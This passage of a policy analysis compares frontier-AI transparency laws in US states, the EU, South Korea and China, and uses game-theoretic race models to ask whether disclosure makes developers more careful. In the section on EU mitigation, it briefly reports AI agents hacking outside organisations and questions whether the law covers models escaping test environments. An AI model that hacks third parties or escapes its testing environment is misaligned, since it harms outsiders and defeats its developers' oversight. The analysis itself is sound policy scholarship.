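The Illinois audit has several limits. It tests whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. It does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the law. The developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year, which may make auditors reluctant to criticise a client. The statute is also unclear about whether state regulators can insist on seeing the unredacted report. It gives officials access "with redactions", but its public-records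 exemption refers to unredacted copies in their possession, so Illinois may have to clarify the rule.

New York requires no audit, and it dropped the special whistleblower protections that California and Illinois include. Its general whistleblower statute still protects workers, including individual contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. However, the amended Act omits California's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting channel.

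In Europe, signatories of the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so. It can therefore investigate how dangerous a model is, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks whether the company kept its promises.

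Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties specific to them. Mätzler found that the Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in some other way.

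### What a breach costs

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. Illinois applies the same scale of penalties to a developer that fails to commission its audit. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and smaller frontier developers face none of them.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher than California's or New York's. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the limit is $60 million. Such a company earns about $115 million in three weeks, so releasing a model three weeks early would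 have to raise its revenue by more than half over that period to cover the largest possible fine. A rise of about 1 percent would cover California's maximum, and a rise of 2.6 percent would cover New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

These figures are maximums, and a company weighs the fine it expects, which also depends on the chance of getting caught. Still, the European figure gives reason to doubt that penalties for breaking disclosure rules must be trivial. The Commission can also impose its fine without first winning a lawsuit, although the company can challenge it in court.

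### Why the European regime also demands mitigation

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against intrusion and theft. A developer that accurately reports a danger but does nothing to reduce it has not complied. The requirement reflects the Act's roots in European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must make its product acceptably safe before selling it and produce paperwork to show that it has.

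In California, the company with the leaky filter could release its model after publishing the right documents. Under the Code, it has to define levels of risk in advance and say which are acceptable. It then measures the model against them, allowing a margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model as planned. It must improve the filter, restrict the model or hold it back, regardless of what its rival plans to do in three weeks.

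The company still writes its own criteria, so some of the weakness of California's law remains, but the AI Office can reject criteria that are too lax. If the Office's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require further mitigation, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September 2026 when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a safety standard with strong powers of correction, but it falls short of licensing because the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

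Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance by other means.

There is a serious case against writing mitigation into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three American laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A statute that named particular tests or filters would become outdated. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by stating a general duty and leaving the details to a Code that the EU can update more easily. But "mitigate" gives a developer little guidance about how much is enough, and a small regulator has to settle that question against companies that know their models far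 better than it does.

Another difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The American state laws are clearer on this point because they expressly cover internal use, but they give officials much less power to respond.

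### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires disclosure to both users and the government. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on AI in a high-impact field such as medicine or hiring, and must label generated content. A separate duty applies to the most powerful systems, for which the implementing decree uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Their developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Europe also requires developers to reduce risks and give the evidence to a regulator.

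The penalties are light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A developer that neglects the safety duty can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. For a large company, the ministry's orders and the publicity around them would matter far more than the money.

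China requires developers to disclose a good deal, but mostly to help the state control information. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, it needs the regulator's clearance before it can offer a large model to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines socialist values to discrimination and infringement of privacy, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. Officials can also require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

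The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments, so foreign rivals learn that a model has cleared the process but little about how safe it is. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal use that the American states ask about. Labelling rules added in September 2025 are meant to help people recognise AI-generated material and help authorities trace it. Providers must attach visible or audible labels to much of their output and put information about its origin in the file's metadata, and online platforms check for both.

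### Disclosure of training data

Some transparency laws cover a model's training data rather than what the model might do. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed it. The law has no computation threshold, so it applies to far more than frontier models. The AI Act requires a similar public summary from developers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's template, larger companies are to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. These rules mainly help authors, publishers and others enforce their rights over data that companies have used. They could affect competition by encouraging lawsuits or making data more expensive, but they don't require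 developers to disclose safety tests.

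## Why seeing a rival's safety practices may not change a developer's best choice

Transparency laws give people more information about developers, but whether this changes the race depends on what each developer gains by hurrying. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the Act, describes a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one.

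In a simple game, two developers each choose to be Careful, testing for as long as the model needs, or Fast, cutting tests to launch sooner. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and its rival's are symmetric. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the incentives.

| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is Careful | 50 | 10 |
| Developer is Fast | 70 | 35 |

If its rival is Careful, a developer earns 70 by being Fast and 50 by being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it earns 35 by being Fast and 10 by being Careful. Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

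Suppose a law makes both developers publish their testing schedules. The four numbers stay the same, so the best choice does too. Correcting a mistaken belief doesn't change the choice either. A developer that wrongly thinks its rival has cut its tests chooses Fast and expects 35. When it learns that the rival hasn't cut them, it still chooses Fast but now expects 70.

Bores's RAISE Act originally included a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases as well as publication requirements. The ban would have ruled out some Fast choices, but lawmakers later removed it.

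### Whether developers are really in this game

The result depends on 70 being more than 50, and some executives have suggested that this isn't true for them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

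Their model shows how both statements could be sincere. Two companies advance a technology, and each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each company continues regardless of what the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

To make the same change in the table, suppose that whenever either developer is Fast, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both payoffs. Being the only Fast developer is then worth 49 on average, slightly less than the 50 each developer gets when both are Careful, so Careful becomes the best reply to a Careful rival. Fast is still the best reply to a Fast rival, because the risk of disaster is the same either way and Fast yields 24.5 on average, compared with 7 for Careful. In this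 version, learning that a rival is Careful could by itself change a developer's decision.

This is an exception to the sceptical argument, but its conditions are hard to meet. Executives must believe that the risk is large (above about 29 percent with these numbers) and count it as their own company's loss. Harm to outsiders doesn't count unless they choose to include it. Executives also give up nothing by saying at a conference that they would pause if everyone else did.

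*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice for two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85, and a country that loses safely may still keep part of the prize. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This argument is stronger when a country loses less by coming second.

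### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose instead that when disclosure reveals that a Fast developer cuts its tests, customers, insurers or courts impose a loss of p on it. Fast now earns 70 − p against a Careful rival and 35 − p against a Fast one. Without the penalty, choosing Fast over Careful gains a developer 20 against a Careful rival and 25 against a Fast one. Careful therefore becomes the better choice when p exceeds 20 in the first case and 25 in the second.

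**If the penalty p is below 20, fast is still better in both cases.** The law produces an accurate public record of the race and lowers each developer's earnings from 35 to 35 − p, but it doesn't make either developer more careful. The state laws' fines alone are small enough that they could easily fall in this range for a large company.

**When the penalty is between 20 and 25, both developers being Careful and both being Fast are stable outcomes**, because neither developer gains by switching alone. At a penalty of 22, two Careful developers earn 50 each, and one that switched would get 48. Two Fast developers earn 13 each, and one that switched would get 10. So each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At this penalty, Careful is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to be Careful too. At a penalty of 24, a 20 percent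 chance is enough.

In this range, published safety practices both lead to the penalty and give each developer a reason to trust the other. A common starting date would help because both developers could change their practices at the same time. But the same law with the same penalties could succeed in one market and fail in another, depending on what the developers expected when it took effect.

If the penalty for being Fast is above 25, Careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other. That is a heavy penalty in this example, more than 70 percent of the 35 that a developer earns when both are Fast.

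These thresholds apply to a developer's expected loss, which depends on its chance of exposure. If outsiders notice only half of all cut tests, the loss in each exposed case must reach 40 to affect the developer's choice and 50 to determine it. Vague frameworks and missing audits therefore weaken a law even if its penalties look severe.

The penalty may also shrink when both developers are racing. Customers can leave a Fast developer for a Careful one, but if both are Fast, they have no Careful developer to switch to. A loss that came only from customers might be 30 when the rival is Careful and close to zero when it is Fast. Such a penalty could help keep an already careful industry from starting a race, but it could not end a race already under way. Court-awarded damages would not depend on the rival's conduct in this way.

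### Repeated play, the best theoretical case for disclosure

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each stays Careful until it sees the other go Fast, and then goes Fast for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A developer that goes Fast first gains 20 in that round, then loses 15 in every later round, because it earns 35 instead of 50.

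Whether a developer gains from the breach depends on the discount factor, d, which is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. Staying careful forever is worth 50/(1 − d), and a breach is worth 70 + 35d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good as a breach when 50 ≥ 70 − 35d, which means that d must be at least 20/35, or about 0.57. In that case, the threat of losing the other developer's restraint is enough to sustain care, even if no customer or court acts.

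This reply to the sceptics depends on disclosure, because a developer can't respond to a breach it hasn't seen. If the breach stays hidden for k rounds, the cheating developer gets 70 in each. The condition then becomes d^k ≥ 20/35, so for a breach hidden for four rounds, d must be about 0.87 or more.

With rounds of one month, the condition sets a limit on secrecy:

| Weight on the next month | Longest a breach can stay hidden without making it pay |
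|---|---|
| 0.98 | 27 months |
| 0.95 | 10 months |
| 0.90 | 5 months |
| 0.80 | 2 months |

The weight a company gives next month's payoffs, relative to this month's, depends on its chances of staying competitive as well as its impatience. If it sees a 10 percent chance each month of going bankrupt or falling behind for good, that weight can be at most 0.90.

Some duties in the American laws force disclosure soon enough to help deter a developer from cutting back on safety. A developer that openly weakens its framework must publish the change within 30 days, which is soon enough in every row of the table. But if it quietly skips a promised test, it can stay silent until the transparency report, perhaps many months later. Illinois's yearly audit could reveal a skipped test more than a year later, which would deter only a developer with a monthly weight of about 0.96 or higher. The difference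 between California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline hardly matters here, because rivals see neither report.

Grim triggers are also brittle, because if one developer misreads a vague document as evidence of a breach, both race forever. A more forgiving strategy would return to Careful after a while, but it deters less. One round of retaliation reduces the cheat's payoff by at most 15, less than the 20 it gained. Two rounds are enough only if the discount factor is at least 0.76. Disclosures therefore need to be clear as well as fast, since clarity makes it safer to threaten a lasting response.

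Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. A model with a small set of such conditional strategies reproduced the choices participants made in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of the game in which an unsafe round advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and always earns more in that round, but brings a growing risk of losing everything at the end. From the fifth round on, the race has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. With the payoffs in the first table, that chance would be high enough to keep companies careful if breaches were discovered within two rounds, but not if discovery took three.

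### What recent models find about delay

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that continuously choose how fast to advance their models while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. A model carries no risk while it stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but once the leading model goes beyond that, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or "pacing", in which both keep to the speed of safety research, can be an equilibrium.

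In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead might refuse to slow down first, even though it would earn more by pacing if its rival then paced too. The company earns 0.345 per unit of its current profit if both race, and 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the rival catches up and then paces too, the paper's formulas give about 0.37. The leader therefore has to judge what its rival will do next. A report on the rival's past practices can inform that judgment but not settle it.

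The paper then lets companies hide their internal models until release. When the danger is intermediate, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. Beyond it, a company can secretly build so large a lead that retaliation comes too late to deter cheating. With the same example's values for profits, discounting and safety progress, but a constant risk beyond the safety threshold, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long.

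This result supports transparency, but not necessarily the kind that current laws require. The delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model runs from internal development to release. SB 53 does not shorten it for rivals, because it requires no public report on a new AI model before release. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to reveal progress sooner. Rivals in their model need to see capability, which a description of safety practices may not reveal.

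Faster information about a rival can even do harm. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long, a company that stops first watches its rival pull ahead while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster comes. If the delay is shorter, a company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping too. When companies have only moderate trust in each other, the temptation to wait can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Still faster detection restores that equilibrium. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

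These papers assume two companies that know the risk and correctly calculate their best choice, but real developers disagree about the risk and face several rivals. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research that includes models of AI development and regulation, finds that those models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, so their results may not fit an ordinary market well. Even if the two-company assumptions hold, the papers show only that care is possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both companies racing is still an equilibrium at every delay once they can hide their internal models.

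### A race that someone expects to win

The threat of retaliation deters a breach only if there is a later round in which to retaliate. Suppose that each breach brings some chance of winning outright, after which the winner keeps earning 70 a round and the loser cannot respond. If that chance exceeds 43 percent, the threat cannot sustain care, however much developers value future rounds. If the winner would earn 200 a round instead, the threshold falls to 9 percent. Patience stops helping because a developer that cares more about the future also cares more about a permanent prize.

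If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI competition has no finish line, disclosure is more likely to work, because developers can respond to a rival's breach in later rounds. But developers who expect automated AI research to turn a short lead into a permanent one will still behave as though the last round is near. If a law reveals a breach only after the decisive model exists, the rival gets accurate information too late to act on it.

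*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which two countries agree to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development could reach the frontier. In the paper's illustrative scenario, this takes a follower 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. As the time left to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and speeds, but the mechanism is plausible, so a reporting schedule that is fast enough today may be too slow later.

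### Why companies can't simply agree to be careful

Developers could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing on a pace of development, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn agreements to limit output "per se", without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

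A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the reasons. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that courts might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

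The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Under one proposal, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. This raises little antitrust concern if each developer decides for itself, but a formal agreement between them risks being illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would trigger the pauses, are easier to defend but still restrain competition. As Felstead points out, the commitments, notifications, checks and consequences that would keep developers to a pause are also evidence of an agreement.

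In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called for wider coordination, some of which he said would need government support (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within a day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal pact to slow AI. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

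Congress could reduce the antitrust uncertainty. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 that would protect companies when they share information or coordinate delays to address listed security risks. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The authors, who helped shape the proposal, argue that official guidance alone would not be enough because it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

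A pact to slow down calls for caution because it could also protect established companies from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

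A transparency law avoids part of this difficulty. Each developer publishes because the statute requires it, reads what its rivals have published, and decides alone how to respond. In theory, repeated play requires nothing more, and a decision that a company really makes alone is not an agreement. However, developers that cannot negotiate cannot agree on what counts as Careful, how long retaliation should last, or whether an apparent breach was a misunderstanding. They have to infer all of this from documents that each company wrote for itself.

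## Whether knowing how far ahead rivals are makes a race safer

The Careful/Fast game concerned what developers know about each other's safety practices. Developers also learn about each other's capabilities, meaning how good a rival's models are and how soon it will have better ones. A company that learns its rival is only a month behind may decide to skip its last month of testing to stay ahead. Some theorists have therefore argued that revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

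### How a small lead becomes a large risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model behind this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

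A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the loss it feels, called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average, or win by choosing a safety level just below s − L, which is worth slightly less than s − L. It gains nothing by undercutting the leader if s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is L/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity e.

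With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

To see why the leader can't be more careful, suppose it chose a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 1. The trailing team could then win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 percent chance of success to its rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader would reduce its safety in response, and the cuts would continue until the leader's level reached 0.2, where the trailing team could win only by giving up safety altogether. The leader wins, but it would also have won if both teams had been completely safe.

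### Comparing secrecy with openness

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every capability. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

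| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, which is the main basis for the paper's warning that information increases risk. But a developer that tests its own models knows something about its own capability, and no disclosure rule could change that. The 2013 paper treated ignorance as close to the truth because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. For a law today, the useful comparison is between developers that know only their own capability and developers that also know their rivals'. In the model, knowing rivals' capability can reduce or increase the risk. With an enmity of 0.5, it reduces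 the risk from 56 to 42 percent if the maximum capability is 1, but increases it from 19 to 23 percent if the maximum is 2.

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40 percent chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.4, its lead of 0.5 is large enough for it to choose complete safety, and the risk falls to zero. If it instead learns that its rival's capability is 0.8, it lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the risk doubles to 80 percent. Whether openness helps overall depends on how often rivals are close in capability.

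The best two teams are usually closer together when there are more teams. With enmity and maximum capability both set to 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under full openness from 67 to 83 percent. This is worrying for an industry with several frontier developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

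### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness, m:

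chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score)), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.72.

If two rival states start with the same capability and safety level, one that gives up 0.2 of its safety raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 55 percent when decisiveness is 1, to 77 percent when it is 6, and to 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the model becomes the earlier one.

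When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so discovering a near tie does less damage, while discovering a wide gap still calms both sides. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Even above that level, openness isn't always much worse. With no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for this example with or without openness.

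It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the right approach becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to get it.

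If Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon copy any advance in AI, a small lead brings little advantage, and the race is in the range where openness helps. But if automated AI research could make a small lead permanent, decisiveness and enmity would both be high, because losing would be so bad. A disclosure duty that made the race safer this year could therefore make it more dangerous later, if more executives came to expect a decisive lead.

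Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster. This version is closer to the AI industry, where every frontier developer trains and uses powerful models. The more the loser's conduct matters, the higher the risk, whatever the rivals know about each other. This is because each developer alone is slowed by its own caution, but that caution provides only part of the safety.

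### When rivals have to guess

A hidden lead can frighten a rival more than a known one. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would consider itself too far behind to compete. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race.

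The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The United States kept building after it learned how wide the gap was, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The number of missiles is also poor evidence of how carefully either side built them, which is what the model is about.

Other cases suggest that openness can start or speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, then prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These examples fit the model's prediction that openness is dangerous when rivals are close, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often the prediction holds.

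Whether a wide gap makes a race safer also depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same research as finding that a wider gap increases the risk when rivals are very hostile. A trailing state that can't accept losing may use the risky technology if it has little hope of winning safely.

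*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to this worry. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in a laboratory race and found that participants who were behind took more risks. However, they looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The effect of being ahead or behind was also less robust than that of the opponent's last move, and it was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. All participants could see what their opponents had done, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding that information would have made them more careful.

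### Models in which information allows a response

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that rivals in such a model cannot watch and respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore includes the harm that information can do in a close race but omits the main benefit of information when teams choose repeatedly.

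*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes that benefit, but its maximum delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is low enough or high enough, disclosing capability earlier doesn't affect whether companies can keep to a safe pace.

Another recent model suggests that some races would continue even if every company were well informed about its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Once the market exceeds a critical size, companies in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

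The most optimistic result concerns much deeper openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements.

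Gan finds that companies would choose the slower pace even without such a rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No company could get ahead, so none would have a prize to race for. Each company's research would also advance every other company's models, and each would bear all the danger its research added.

This result depends on what the companies publish. A company can learn from a rival's test scores that it is behind, and can use the rival's research findings to catch up. Publishing scores can therefore provoke a race for a lead that publishing findings would eliminate. Current transparency laws don't require developers to reveal their methods and let them redact trade secrets. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish research late and keep some of it private, and that foreign rivals can also use what they publish. In his model, safety audits alone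 don't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before.

### What current laws tell rivals

Under the American state laws, developers disclose a model's capabilities mainly in a transparency report, which they may publish on the day they release the model. Rivals can then test the model themselves. The report might describe dangerous capabilities that the released version's safeguards hide, but it is unlikely to reveal a lead that rivals could not discover within days.

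Rivals would learn much more from information about unreleased models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that a new capability usually existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. California, New York and Illinois require summaries of the risks from internal use, but these go to officials in confidence.

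Because of confidentiality, rivals learn little from these laws that they couldn't find out for themselves. The laws are therefore unlikely to speed up a race by revealing capability, but they also do little to reassure a developer that overestimates a rival's hidden progress, or to warn one whose rival has secretly pulled ahead.

Outside evaluators might preserve some of the benefit of transparency without publishing everything. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator with this kind of access could warn that a model was dangerous without revealing how its maker had built it. But rivals would still learn something from the warning about how advanced the model was, since only a capable model could be dangerous in this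 way.

### Whether developers could race any harder

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcing major milestones would make rivals speed up. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

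He proposes that once a company reaches a set level on certain tests, it should publish its best internal scores on all important measures of capability. It should also publish its argument that its systems are safe, so that many more researchers could look for mistakes in it. He accepts that malicious actors would learn some things sooner, and says he isn't confident in his policy recommendations.

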